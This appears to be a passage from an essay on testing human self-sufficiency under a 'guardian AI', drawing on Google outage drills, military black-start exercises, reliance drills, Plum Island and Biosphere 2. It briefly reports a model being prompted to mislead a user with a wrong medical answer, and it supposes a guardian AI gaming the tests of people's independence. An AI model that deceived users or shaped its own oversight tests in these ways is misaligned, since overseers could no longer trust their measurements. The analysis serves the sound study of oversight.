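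But Google's method makes programs tolerate interruptions, which is easier than doing without Chubby. A program could keep a copy of the last information it received and wait for Chubby to return. It would survive every planned outage but still stop working if Google abolished Chubby. Similarly, a waterworks could store an hour's worth of the guardian's instructions, and its crew would get through each outage without learning to run the pumps themselves.

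In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) point out that users of most online services can't tell 99.99 percent availability from 100 percent, because their own laptops and internet connections fail more often than that. They make an exception for antilock brakes and pacemakers. A guardian AI that watches for engineered pathogens seems closer to a pacemaker than to a search engine, so deliberately switching off that function, even for 13 minutes, might be too dangerous.

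Inspectors could test the guardian's functions one at a time, for example by switching off its help with water while leaving its watch for pathogens running. But the earthquake exercise found problems that appeared only when several things failed together. A water crew might manage well without the guardian as long as the electricity company still had it.

### When AI does the repairs

Google is now handing much of the repair work to AI. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues that Google published in May 2026, describes an agent called AI Operator that responds first when something goes wrong. It investigates the cause and repairs minor faults by itself, but a person must approve its plans for critical operations. It has handled thousands of incidents. If it can't find the cause, or the problem is beyond what it can safely handle, it hands the problem to an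 engineer.

The white paper calls it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with a growing workload. AI tools may let Google's programmers produce four times as much code, which would create more faults than people could repair by hand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to spend their time setting safety limits for AI agents and checking how well the agents work.

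That may well be right for a company that expects to keep its AI. But the same white paper describes a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause every action by AI agents during a catastrophic outage. They would then have to do the work by hand during the outage, after they had stopped practising it. Gan and Gan's simulated staff had a similar problem when their automated checker failed. Google could find out how serious this problem is for its own engineers by running a disaster test with the Red Button pressed.

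More practice wouldn't solve the problem if the work had grown beyond what people could do. Suppose a waterworks has 50 faults a day under the guardian, and its whole staff, fully trained, could repair only 20. To meet the self-sufficiency mandate, the waterworks would have to hire more people or use simpler equipment that breaks less often. The mandate may therefore have to limit how complicated the guardian can make the systems that people would inherit.

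### How a guardian differs from a server

Google's organisers can break the same part twice and reasonably attribute any change in the result to something the staff or the engineers did, because a server can't prepare for a test. A guardian AI might have advance notice of the test and prepare for it, so it could be the cause of an improvement. Google's organisers also control the power and network connections that they cut. People might not have that control if the guardian ran the infrastructure.

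The length of the outages is a more immediate difference. Treynor and colleagues give the example of a service with a target of 99.99 percent availability. They allow two minutes to detect a failure and another five for an engineer to start investigating. In a 13-minute outage, the engineer would have six minutes left to act. They advise automating the switch to a backup wherever possible, because a service that waits for a person has probably already missed its target. Short outages therefore mainly test whether machines can take over from other machines.

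Longer tests would require people to accept a much less reliable guardian.

| Time the guardian is off each quarter | Highest availability it could reach |
|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 99.99% |
| 1 day | 98.9% |
| 1 week | 92.2% |
| 30 days | 66.7% |

Google's large exercises last several days, but the company can still rely on outside electricity, banks and fuel suppliers. The Chubby outages are much shorter. If people switched off a guardian for 13 minutes every quarter for thirty years, they would spend a total of about 26 hours without it. The waterworks' 12-hour reservoir could keep the taps running through each outage.

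## Military bases cut off from the grid, and a proposal to do the same with AI

The US military disconnects whole bases from the commercial power grid, usually for twelve hours or less, to find out whether they can keep working without it. Federal law requires these exercises, whereas Google runs its disaster tests voluntarily. The law is a useful model for a self-sufficiency mandate because it requires bases to go without outside power as well as plan for losing it. One proposal would have chemical plants and other institutions use a similar test to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI.

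### How to black out a base

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Defense Department, began the exercises in 2018. By September 2025 it had held them at 33 installations, with outages of up to 15 hours that affected more than 800,000 people, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*.

Preparation takes months. The researchers visit the base several times, study each building and the work people do in it, and plan how to cut the power without hurting anyone. They also introduce the people who run the utilities to the people who depend on them, some of whom have never spoken to each other. If the preparation turns up a fault, the base can fix it before the outage. In *Powering Through the Dark* (Broughton, 2025), Martha Kiene, who leads the Army engineers' power reliability programme, says planning is 85 percent of the exercise.

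During the outage, the base's own staff have to deal with whatever happens while the researchers watch. Organisers sometimes add simulated problems, such as a cyberattack or the loss of a backup power plant. In July 2026, March Air Reserve Base in California combined its outage with a simulated 7.4-magnitude earthquake (Sitterding, 2026, *March Conducts an Energy Resilience Readiness Exercise*). Afterwards, the base gets a report that lists what happened in each building and when, traces how one failure led to another, and recommends repairs.

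People on the base get limited warning of an outage, though it can still be substantial. In *Energy Resilience Readiness Exercises (ERRE) and Black Start Exercise (BSE)* (2025), Joint Base Lewis-McChord told residents to expect a "no-notice" outage in July. Five smaller outages had already taken place in particular areas. The base advised residents to charge their phones and make plans for refrigerated medicines. It withheld only the day of the outage, because keeping the whole exercise secret would have been dangerous for anyone with medical equipment at home.

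Each exercise cost between $250,000 and $500,000 in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019). At those prices, the fifteen exercises a year that the law now requires across the Army, Navy and Air Force would cost at most $7.5 million.

### What stopped working

Many of the faults were in the backup equipment. Batteries meant to keep electronics running until a generator took over had worn out or ran down too soon, so rooms of communications equipment lost power and people couldn't use their phones and computers. Some staff had assumed that a generator supplied their whole building when it supplied only part of it. Elsewhere the generators ran the computers but not the air conditioning, and the computers overheated and shut down. In one hangar, the pressure dropped at the moment a switch reset, which set off the fire-suppression system by mistake and covered everything in foam.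 The cause would have been hard to find without a record of when each event happened.

Most of these bases had already been testing their generators. At some of them, the monthly test meant running the engine for a few minutes with the building still connected to the grid (Gest, 2025, *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*). A generator could pass that test every month for years without anybody learning which rooms it powered. The inspector who switched off the guardian's advice at our waterworks but left its dashboards running made a similar mistake.

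Testing one building at a time also misses failures that spread between buildings. At Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, technicians regularly tested the generators at individual facilities. When the base lost power for over 12 hours in November 2020, it found weaknesses it had overlooked, including some in its communications networks. *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug* (Stapleton, 2020) quotes a base official who said that links between buildings don't show up in short, local outages.

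Robert McMahon, then an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress in 2019 that the most important lesson was how poorly senior leaders, including himself, had understood the difference between what they expected and "what actually occurred". Google's engineers had learned much the same thing about their own systems.

There is some evidence that the exercises help in real emergencies. Defense One's *The Army wants its installations to be energy islands* (2025) quotes an Army official as saying that after Hurricane Helene in 2024, two bases that had held successful exercises were running again within an hour of losing power, while one that had not took days. But this is one official's remark about three bases. The storm may have damaged them differently, and the two that recovered quickly may already have had better equipment. If the exercises did help, we also can't tell whether the staff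 had learned something or the bases had replaced bad generators.

### Two exercises in April 2026

Fort Stewart in Georgia lost power at 8.30am on 8 April 2026. Its generators started within a minute, and more than 15 evaluators watched how people coped and how well buildings functioned. Power returned during the day to places including housing, schools, childcare centres and the hospital.

U.S. Army (2026) describes the long preparation for the exercise. The Army chose the base in 2024. A year before the exercise, staff began cutting power to one circuit a month at Fort Stewart and another at Hunter Army Airfield, which belongs to the same garrison. They met after each test to discuss what had gone wrong, and they repaired faults in the generators. They eventually knew the month of the exercise but not the day. The exercise was at least the base's second, because *DoD's new climate drill*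 (Cusick, 2022) lists Fort Stewart among the bases that had completed one by September 2022.

After all this, Fort Stewart would have been much better prepared for a storm in May. But the preparation makes the exercise weak evidence about bases that haven't had a year to get ready, or about how Fort Stewart would have coped on an ordinary day in 2024. An inspector would probably learn more about that from the first few monthly tests, before the repairs, even though cutting one circuit can't show how failures spread between circuits.

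A week earlier, Camp Humphreys in South Korea had held an eight-hour exercise that left out much more. Staff cut power only to selected facilities. Nagan (2026) reports in *No power, no problem* that they spared family housing, barracks, the base's grocery and general stores, and some family and recreation facilities, including the child development centre.

Sparing families from a power cut can change the result in the offices and workshops that do lose power, although it seems kind and makes an exercise much easier to arrange. Kiene told Gest that when a childcare centre closes, soldiers have to leave work to collect their children, and that the exercises are meant to expose problems like this. At Camp Humphreys, the centre still had electricity, so parents could stay at work, though some would have had to leave in a real blackout.

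The engineer who led the Fort Stewart exercise stressed that it was not a pass/fail evaluation, and the Camp Humphreys exercise was also ungraded. Leaving out grades encourages people to admit faults and helps bases ask for money to fix them. Under a mandate, though, someone would eventually have to decide whether a place had passed.

### A plan, a target and a demonstration

Congress created the legal duty in 2021, in Section 2920 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. The section also sets a target and requires planning, but a base could satisfy either requirement and still be unable to function without the grid.

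By the end of fiscal year 2030, each base must have the energy it needs for its critical missions at least 99.9 percent of the time, which allows just under nine hours without power a year. A base with no working generators would still meet this target if the local grid failed for only six hours that year, because grid power counts the same as power the base generates itself. A mandate that taps work a certain share of the time would have the same weakness, since a guardian AI could meet it by running the waterworks itself.

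The duty to plan is more useful. Planners must identify each base's critical missions, how much energy those missions need and for how long, and how long the present supply would last. But they can get the answers wrong. A planner who mistakenly believes a generator supplies a whole building will write that down, and nobody will notice until the power goes off.

The law therefore also requires "black start exercises," in which outside energy is cut off before the base turns on its own generators. If the base started its generators first, the exercise wouldn't show whether they could start without outside power. Each military department must hold these exercises on at least five installations a year through fiscal year 2032.

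In a 2022 essay for the Marine Corps Gazette, Walker Mills and Nicholas Judson point out that a tabletop exercise, in which leaders talk through an imaginary blackout, can cover days or weeks, while a real disconnection covers hours. But leaders can discuss only the weaknesses that somebody at the table already knows about or discovers while preparing. Mills and Judson add that the skill of managing an outage fades without practice, and that some of the people responsible may never have done it. It would make sense for a mandate to combine discussions of long emergencies with real disconnections that test the assumptions made in them.

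However, the law requires very little as a demonstration of ability. It sets no minimum length for the exercises and doesn't require every base to take part, though Army accounts often describe it as requiring every installation to run without outside power, for eight hours in some versions. A department that tested five of its 100 bases each year, without repeats, would need 20 years to test them all. The law also sets no pass mark, and it lets organisers leave out housing, shops and recreation facilities where this is technically feasible. It names no penalty for holding too few exercises, and the Navy planned only three in 2022, according to Cusick.

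The definition of energy covers electricity, natural gas, steam, and heated or chilled water, but not diesel. A base could apparently bring in generator fuel from outside throughout an exercise and still comply.

### Hours of practice for months of need

The exercises are also much shorter than the emergencies the military wants to survive. The U.S. Army's *The Future of Army Energy* (2017) describes a requirement to supply critical missions with power and water for at least 14 days. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a programme called FORTRESS. *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages* (Skinner, 2026) describes it as preparation for losing normal supply chains. Every major base must now be able to operate alone for 90 days, according to *Pentagon Prepping U.S. Military Bases to Survive 90 Days Without Help* (WJR, 2026).

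The Texas National Guard has come closest to a long test. In April 2026 it ran for 72 hours on microgrids, local power networks that can work without the main grid. The Texas Military Department's *Powering Through the Dark* (2026) says this beat the Defense Department's previous record by more than 26 hours.

| Time without outside power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | Fort Stewart and Camp Humphreys exercises, April 2026 |
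| 24 hours | Longest Air Force exercise as of March 2025 |
| 72 hours | Texas National Guard's record on microgrids, April 2026 |
| 5 days | Longest that a legally required exercise may last |
| 14 days | Army requirement for critical missions, 2017 |
| 90 days | Pentagon requirement for major bases, 2026 |

Long outages cause problems that short ones don't. A generator that runs for 24 hours on a full tank needs no refuelling during an eight-hour exercise, but it needs refuelling 13 times in a 14-day emergency and 89 times in a 90-day one, while hundreds of other generators need fuel too. The Air Force had held 32 exercises by May 2025, typically of 12 hours or less. Broughton notes that the 24-hour outage at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia gave staff a rare chance to carry out their refuelling plan. Staff also experienced working at night with little light.

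The legally required exercises can't last longer than five days, so they can't show that a base would survive for 90. Unless the Pentagon arranges much longer ones, bases will have to meet the new requirement on paper, and compliance could start to become a formality even where the law requires a real test.

Nearly everything published about these exercises comes from the armed forces or the laboratory that designed them, so we should expect the accounts to be favourable. An independent check may come from the Pentagon's inspector general. In DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Black Start Exercises* (2025), the office announced that it would assess how effectively the military had carried out exercises in the Indo-Pacific and whether it had corrected the faults they revealed. The second question is important because the law requires exercises but no repairs. (The Army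 does have its bases submit plans for corrective action.)

A self-sufficiency mandate could copy the rule that the outside supply must go off before the backup comes on. It would also need a minimum test length and a pass mark. Test sites should be picked at random, a few weeks ahead, so that the guardian's operators couldn't spend a year preparing one waterworks and present it as typical.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

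The proposal for AI is called "proof-of-control". Its author asks whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, if it had to start this week. Like Shelby, the author gives little weight to promises that people will take over if an AI fails, and wants managers to have seen them do it.

The proposal's main example is a chemical plant. AI in such plants mostly advises the operators, for instance by suggesting temperatures and pressures or sorting alarms. Safety systems that don't depend on the AI shut equipment down within seconds if it becomes dangerous, so losing the AI should not cause an explosion. The danger is that the operators will no longer know how to keep the plant running.

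Under the proposal, the plant decides in advance when to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. A failed sensor that feeds the AI bad data would be enough, as would a confirmed leak or an operator's sense that the AI's recommendations don't fit the gauge readings. The operator at the controls can declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist. The shift supervisor decides how long to keep the AI off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff investigate the AI, but they can't overrule an urgent safety decision.

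The plant then measures the time to safe manual control, which is how long operators without AI take to stabilize the equipment within its prescribed limits. The author suggests 30 minutes as a possible target.

To show how this might go, the author imagines a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. An AI has helped run it for three years. Then the AI starts recommending more aggressive settings, the column begins to swing between extremes, and the security team notices suspicious activity in the AI's software. The operators switch the AI off. Their main dashboard disappears, and they face a long, unsorted list of alarms. Newer staff don't know the normal manual settings, and one junior operator has never run the column without AI except in training slides. Stabilising the column takes considerably longer than the 15 to 30 minutes the team had expected.

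This scenario is hypothetical, so the delay is the author's guess about what a real test would find. The guess is reasonable given what the blackouts revealed on military bases, but it isn't evidence that chemical workers have lost these skills.

A fixed target of 30 minutes could also mislead. If pressure in the column would reach its safety limit 20 minutes after the AI was switched off, a crew that needed 25 minutes would meet the target, but the safety system would already have shut the column down. The target should depend on how quickly each piece of equipment would reach its safety limit.

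Operators could also make a plant safe by shutting it down. A chemical company may find three days without production acceptable, but a town can't go that long without water. An inspector at a waterworks should therefore measure how much clean water people receive over the whole 72 hours, as well as how quickly the crew gets the pumps under control.

Three days is a better length than eight hours for testing people. A plant with two 12-hour shifts a day would go through six shifts, so it couldn't rely on its best operators throughout. An eight-hour exercise could fit inside a single shift. But three days is still short enough for people to put off difficult work until the AI comes back, as some of the Korean volunteers did.

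The author would at first bring the AI back only as an adviser. People would continue to run the equipment and compare their decisions with its advice, which would show whether they can still disagree with the AI and be right. Because people would have live help from the AI again, an inspector shouldn't count this period towards the 72 hours.

The Texas exercise lasted exactly as long as the proposed test, but it was easier in two ways. The Texans replaced grid electricity with electricity from generators, solar panels and batteries, which ran their computers just as well. A plant that loses its AI has to replace it with people, who may be slower and out of practice. Engineers can also check with a meter that no current is entering a base, but they have no such instrument for detecting whether AI is still helping a chemical plant, perhaps through a supplier's delivery schedule or a forecast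 printed the day before.

### An AI that stays on and gives bad advice

Rensin would have colleagues give wrong answers for a day, to see whether the rest of the team noticed. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an equivalent for AI. In a reliance drill, the AI stays on, but an investigator secretly puts mistakes into its advice. People pass if they reject the mistakes rather than act on them. Companies already do something similar when they send their own staff fake scam emails.

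Hunter and colleagues show how easy it is to produce such mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a medical exam question that it usually answers correctly, along with a hidden instruction to mislead the user. The model chose the wrong heart condition and gave a plausible explanation.

The proposal's main example is doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error, planted on purpose. If a doctor tried to send it, the system would block the email and tell the doctor about the mistake. A doctor who handled 40 drafts a day would see a planted error about once every 25 working days. That is rare enough to test how doctors normally check drafts, though it would take years to learn much about any one doctor.

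The drills may make staff anxious, lead them to distrust good advice, or push them to other AI tools that nobody is monitoring. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend explaining each drill afterwards and checking whether it did any harm. They would let doctors suspend the drills in an emergency, and would allow drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

Passing a reliance drill doesn't mean that someone could work without AI. Suppose the guardian AI tells our waterworks crew to fix a leak by closing a valve on the wrong side of town. The crew might pass because they see that this is absurd, but have no idea which valve to close. A more experienced crew might fail because the advice has been right for years and they approve it without reading it, even though they could trace the leak by hand in a blackout.

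Hunter and colleagues define people as over-reliant when they try to follow an AI's advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. Somebody who couldn't solve the problem at all is therefore not over-reliant, however much they need the AI. This definition suits an employer who wants competent staff to stay alert, but a mandate is mainly about the people the definition leaves out, who have nothing better than the AI's advice.

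An investigator applying the definition also has to test people without AI to learn how well they do alone. Hunter and colleagues propose an experiment that would do this with at least 150 medical students. One group would answer exam questions unaided, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted mistakes, with feedback afterwards. The experiment would show whether the drills make people less over-reliant and whether they also make people reject good advice.

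People living under a guardian AI would need to pass both kinds of test. Hunter and colleagues note that having the AI produce its own mistakes is usually more efficient than writing them by hand, but a guardian that did this could control how hard the mistakes were to spot.

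## Physically isolated trials: Plum Island and Biosphere 2

A chemical plant that switches off its AI can still get help through its suppliers. In a physically isolated trial, such help has to cross a boundary, where someone can stop it or at least record it. Outside help still got into two such trials, one in which electricity crews spent a week restarting a small power grid on Plum Island, off New York, and one in which eight people lived for two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass habitat in Arizona.

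### A power grid built to be attacked

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to find out how American utilities could restart the grid after a cyberattack shut it down. *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), an abstract from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that few operators would let anybody attack the system that supplies their customers. DARPA therefore set up a separate grid on Plum Island and left the island's animal disease laboratory on its normal supply. From 1 to 7 November 2018, utility crews tried to restart the small grid while a team of hackers, also funded by DARPA, repeatedly shut it down.

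Large power stations need electricity to start, much as a car engine needs a battery. In a black start, engineers begin with a small generator and use it to energise a chain of substations, which change the voltage and switch circuits on and off, until they can start something bigger. (The exercises at military bases share the name, but they mainly test whether a base's own backup supply works.)

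The November 2018 grid had two mock utilities, each with its own control centre. The utilities began with power from a diesel generator. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes substations in trailers and 40 or 50 circuit breakers, and *The Hail Mary Plan to Restart a Hacked US Electric Grid* (Newman, 2018) reports seven low-voltage substations. Descriptions from other years differ. In T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), a participant mentions one power plant and two substations, and by May 2020 the grid had three utilities.

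In the scenario, the power had been off for a month, so the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, reports that Utility B had orders to keep one derelict building powered whatever else happened. Inflatable dancing figures, like those at car dealerships, stood on the roof so that the crews could see from a distance whether the building had power.

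Utility B assumed that it couldn't trust its computers and first restored power by sending workers out to flip switches. Ukrainian utilities had recovered from a real cyberattack in the same way in December 2015. The method requires switches that a person can move, and a guardian AI might see no reason to install them.

The crews and researchers then lost a whole day because they mistook an ordinary irregularity in the grid for hacking. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*, both utilities were supplying the building by the sixth day. The hackers then wiped data, which forced the crews to rebuild many of the network's settings, and Utility B lost power. On the last day, another attack tripped the breakers in all seven substations, but the crews had the building running again by the end of the day.

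That success is weak evidence of the crews' skill, because the hackers had prepared about ten days' worth of attacks and used harder ones whenever the crews did well. The crews were therefore almost certain to succeed narrowly. This suited DARPA, which wanted to find the limits of its equipment. An inspector checking a self-sufficiency mandate could use the same method, but would have to score the crew by how hard the attacks had become when it could no longer cope.

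### Emergency tools that needed normal conditions

DARPA was mainly testing new tools for such emergencies, including sensors that physically check whether a line carries power, so they don't rely on data a hacker could fake. Tim Yardley led the University of Illinois team that built the test grid. He told Roehrs (2020), in *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*, that the team had found some of the tools were "making assumptions that likely wouldn't hold in a real grid restoration emergency". The project had at first done most of its testing in the university's own facilities, where such assumptions are easy to miss.

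Probably the most useful finding from Plum Island for anyone preparing to live without a guardian AI is that people may be worse off when an emergency tool fails than if they had never had it, because they plan around it. Yardley didn't list the faulty assumptions, but the 2018 exercise suggests what they can look like. Rain grounded the researchers' balloon, which could map where power was flowing. Other tools worked only after the researchers who had built them came to adjust them.

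Physical separation can reveal assumptions that an ordinary AI-off exercise misses. Suppose our waterworks keeps a simple backup controller in case the guardian disappears, and that the controller must confirm its software licence over the internet every morning. It will work if the crew tests it in the usual building with the guardian's advice switched off, but it will fail on the first morning in a place with no internet.

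The Plum Island trials isolated crews from the mainland's electricity much more than from outside help. The crews came from utilities across the country, the National Guard supplied radios, and the researchers waited on Long Island. When a tool needed work, the researchers took the next ferry, which delayed the crew by an hour or two. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said that in a real blackout the wait could be days or more, because a few experts would have to serve everyone.

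That difference could decide the result. A crew that needed five visits during the week would spend 10 hours waiting if each visit took two hours to arrive, but 15 days if each took three days, which is more than twice the length of the exercise.

Weiss wanted people without special training to be able to use the tools by reading a manual. In the last exercise, in October 2020, utility volunteers and National Guard members operated the tools themselves, according to University of Illinois' *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). This made the crews less dependent on the researchers. But because of the pandemic, many participants joined remotely from around the country, so the exercise came to depend on communications that a real attack might cut.

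### Two years under glass

The boundary on Plum Island mainly protected the outside world from the exercise. The boundary of Biosphere 2 was supposed to keep the outside world out. Its builders filled just over three acres of airtight glass and steel with a farm, a rainforest, a small ocean and about 3,800 species. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 and came out two years later. Allen and Nelson (1999), in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)*, give the aims as growing all the crew's food, recycling all waste and water, and losing less than 10 percent of the air a year. (John Allen co-founded the project and Mark Nelson was one of the eight.)

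Oxygen fell unexpectedly, from 20.9 percent of the air at the start to about 18 percent after five months and 14.2 percent by mid-January 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Biosphere Crew to End Stay in a World of Their Own* (1993) reports that the crew were by then breathing about as much oxygen as people get at 13,400 feet, and that they suffered from fatigue, migraines and sleeplessness. The managers pumped in oxygen, which raised the level to about 19.5 percent. Nelson said he felt as if he had gone from 175 years old back to his own age.

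The managers had to act before anyone knew the cause. Taber MacCallum (1993), in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions*, wrote from inside on 27 January that the crew didn't know where all the oxygen had gone. Later research traced the loss to microbes in the rich soil, which used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. The building's bare concrete absorbed much of that carbon dioxide before plants could use it to produce oxygen.

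### What came through the airlock

Other things had entered Biosphere 2 well before the oxygen. Two weeks into the trial, crew member Jane Poynter cut off a fingertip in a threshing machine. The crew's doctor reattached it but later decided she needed hospital surgery. She left on 11 October and returned within hours with a duffel bag the managers had given her.

| What went in | When | When the managers disclosed it |
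|---|---|---|
| Three months' food for the crew | Before the doors closed | 4 January 1992 |
| Duffel bag of supplies | 11 October 1991 | 4 January 1992 |
| 600,000 cubic feet of outside air | 9 December 1991 | 19 December 1991 |

These dates come from the Los Angeles Times article *Charges of Deception, Commercialism Fill the Air at Biosphere* (1992), which also reports that the managers installed a machine to remove carbon dioxide shortly before the doors closed, without announcing it. Zimmer (2019) writes in the New York Times that staff also delivered seeds, vitamins, mouse traps and other supplies twice a month.

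The delay in disclosing the bag did more harm than anything known to have been in it. The managers eventually listed plastic bags, two reference books, maps of the plants, film, acid and computer parts. A critic alleged that it also held spare airlock seals, which would have let the crew open the door without leaving evidence. The company denied this. Poynter later told the Arizona Daily Star that the bag contained a plant and a computer board, and that not showing the contents had led to speculation. If an independent witness had photographed the contents that day, there would have been little to dispute.

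The surgery matters more than the bag for judging self-sufficiency. A group of eight that included a doctor needed a hospital within two weeks, and a record of goods alone would omit that.

The Biosphere 2 crew also received help in the form of information. Allen and Nelson explain that support staff outside could adjust the habitat's controls over the computer network, and that outsiders could guide the crew through repairs by video. Electricity, heating and cooling came from outside too. A guardian AI's help would consist largely of information, so an inspector would have to record every message and control signal that crossed the boundary, as well as every person and package.

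Even a small unrecorded leak can hide a fatal problem. Allen, Nelson and Alling point out in *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics* that the building leaked 1 to 2 percent of its air a day after later managers altered it, and that nobody could have tracked the oxygen loss with a leak that large. A rough calculation supports them. During the trial, oxygen fell by about 0.014 percentage points a day. If the habitat had exchanged 1 percent of its air with the outside each day, it would also have regained 1 percent of its missing oxygen. The fall would have stopped once 1.4 points were missing, because 1 percent of 1.4 is 0.014. The crew would have lived comfortably at about 19.5 percent oxygen and might have concluded that the habitat could sustain them.

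### Whether the trial still counted

Critics thought the openings had ruined the trial. An ecologist told the Los Angeles Times in 1992 that the fresh air, stored food and outside energy disqualified it as a closed experiment. After the oxygen delivery and the scientific advisers' resignation, TIME's *Biosphere or Biostunt* said the project was beginning to look less like science and more like a $150 million stunt.

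Biosphere 2's defenders replied that they had built an experiment to learn from, so a failure didn't make it worthless. Allen and Nelson write that one of the original aims was to analyse the causes of any failure. The ecologist E. P. Odum wrote in 1993 that it would be a measure of success if the crew came out alive and healthy.

Both sides have a point, because they were judging different claims. The trial failed to show that eight people could live in the habitat for two years without supplies from outside. But it showed something more useful, that a dangerous shortage of oxygen would have stopped them after about 16 months. The designers could then improve the habitat, and a second crew grew all its own food for six months in 1994.

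However, this defence works only if people know what went in and when, and parts of the record are doubtful or missing. The air pumped in that December, less than eleven weeks into the trial, replaced a tenth of the habitat's air, yet officials later said the habitat leaked less than 10 percent a year. A NASA scientist questioned how they had calculated that rate. Zimmer reports that most of the sensor data were never analysed or published, and that the University of Arizona, which now owns the building, doesn't have the data.

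### Running longer than the stores last

Stored food and spare parts can hide a failure, just as the reservoir did in the waterworks' four-hour test. If people produce a share *p* of what they use and begin with a store that would last *S* months alone, it will last *S*/(1 − *p*) months. Officials said in 1993 that the Biosphere 2 crew had grown 88 percent of their food. At that rate, a three-month store would have lasted 3/0.12, or 25 months, so a two-year trial would have ended a month before the shortage began. Allen and Nelson's later figure is 81 percent, which gives about 16 months.

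This assumes a steady harvest, but cloudy weather stunted the first crops. The crew also drew on their bodies' energy reserves, losing an average of 16 percent of their body weight, which people can't keep doing for long.

The oxygen in the air at the start was also a store. If the trial had lasted only three months, it would have ended with oxygen at about 19 percent, and probably nobody would have felt ill. An inspector therefore needs to measure how fast each store is shrinking, including those that people don't think of as stores, and either continue the trial until the first one runs out or calculate when it would.

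Some stores of supplies would outlast any practical test. The Biosphere 2 workshop held parts for every type of pump, enough to rebuild pumps up to four times. The crew spent only about 5 percent of their working time on repairs, but they were fitting parts made by others. People who had lost a guardian AI would eventually have to make the parts themselves or find someone who could.

An inspector can save time by starting with the stores nearly empty, as DARPA did when it assumed that a month had passed and the batteries were flat. Suppose our waterworks uses 10 pump seals a month and has 240 on the shelf. It would pass a two-year trial without making any. If the inspector locked away 230 on the first day, the crew would have to find a way to make or replace seals within a month. The locked-up seals would still be available if the town's water were at risk.

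### Deciding in advance when to open the doors

No decent organiser would let people suffocate to complete an experiment, so if an isolated trial puts lives at risk and goes badly enough, the organisers will open it. They should decide beforehand what would make them open it and how they would count the result.

*Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* describes a later trial in Shenzhen, China, where the organisers normally kept the cabins closed but ventilated them if oxygen fell below 19.0 percent. Under that rule, Biosphere 2 would have needed fresh air after a little over three months. Its crew would have avoided the migraines, and the designers would have learned much sooner that something was wrong.

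A cautious limit interferes with the trial less than it seems to, if crossing it counts as a failure. The inspector would record that the air supply had failed in the fourth month, let in fresh air, and continue the trial to see how the farm and the machinery held up. Without this rule, the organisers would be tempted to call each delivery a minor exception. Poynter's surgery could likewise have been recorded as one medical need that the group couldn't meet by itself.

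The rule also has to specify who may open the doors. In April 1994, during the second crew's stay, the owner fired the project's managers. Two members of the first crew, who feared for the people inside, opened five doors before dawn and broke the seals. Zimmer writes that this effectively ended the experiment. If the organisers had given an independent safety officer the power to stop the trial, worried outsiders could have taken their concerns to that officer.

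### What a wall can't keep out

Isolated trials have so far been either small or short. Biosphere 2 held eight people and the Shenzhen trial held four. A 370-day trial in Beijing that began in 2017 used eight volunteers, who took turns in two groups of four, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. The US Energy Department now holds a yearly exercise on Plum Island with more than 300 people, but it lasts five days, according to Huffman (2026) in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*.

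Uncommon problems rarely arise in trials with small groups. If an illness strikes one person in a thousand each year, the chance that any of eight people will get it in two years is about 1.6 percent, so a trial like Biosphere 2 would almost never show whether the group could treat it. A trial with eight people also cannot show whether a country could run its courts or hold an election without the guardian.

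The Biosphere 2 crew and the utility workers on Plum Island were also volunteers. People who agree to live behind glass for two years are probably healthier, more adaptable and more committed than average. The developers who wouldn't work without AI for METR's study would be even less likely to volunteer for isolation. A government could avoid this problem by isolating a whole town, but it would have to confine children and sick people who hadn't agreed.

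A boundary that stops messages and goods can't remove what people already know. If the guardian told our crew the week before a trial which pumps were likely to fail, they would carry that advice in with them. Like stored supplies, the advice would help a great deal in the first month and much less after a year, when different pumps were failing, so a longer trial would reduce its effect. A longer trial would help less if the guardian had planned for it years earlier, for example by choosing which pumps the town bought.

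## A guardian that stands by and would rescue people who fail

People inside a sealed habitat still know that somebody outside can help them. The managers of Biosphere 2, for example, pumped in oxygen. A guardian AI could similarly stand by throughout a test, staying silent and sending nothing in, but acting if people were about to come to serious harm. If they succeeded without its help, the success would seem to be theirs. It's harder to say whether they would have done the same with no rescue available, and a benevolent guardian would have trouble convincing them that it wouldn't rescue them.

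### An intervener who never has to act

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In its best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is good at predicting what Jones will decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force him to do it, with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

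Jones could not have avoided the action. Frankfurt nevertheless thinks he deserves as much praise or blame as if Black had not been there, because Black's readiness to intervene had no effect on him. Similarly, if our waterworks crew finds and repairs a burst main while a guardian looks on, it seems to deserve as much credit as it would without the guardian, even though the town would have had water either way.

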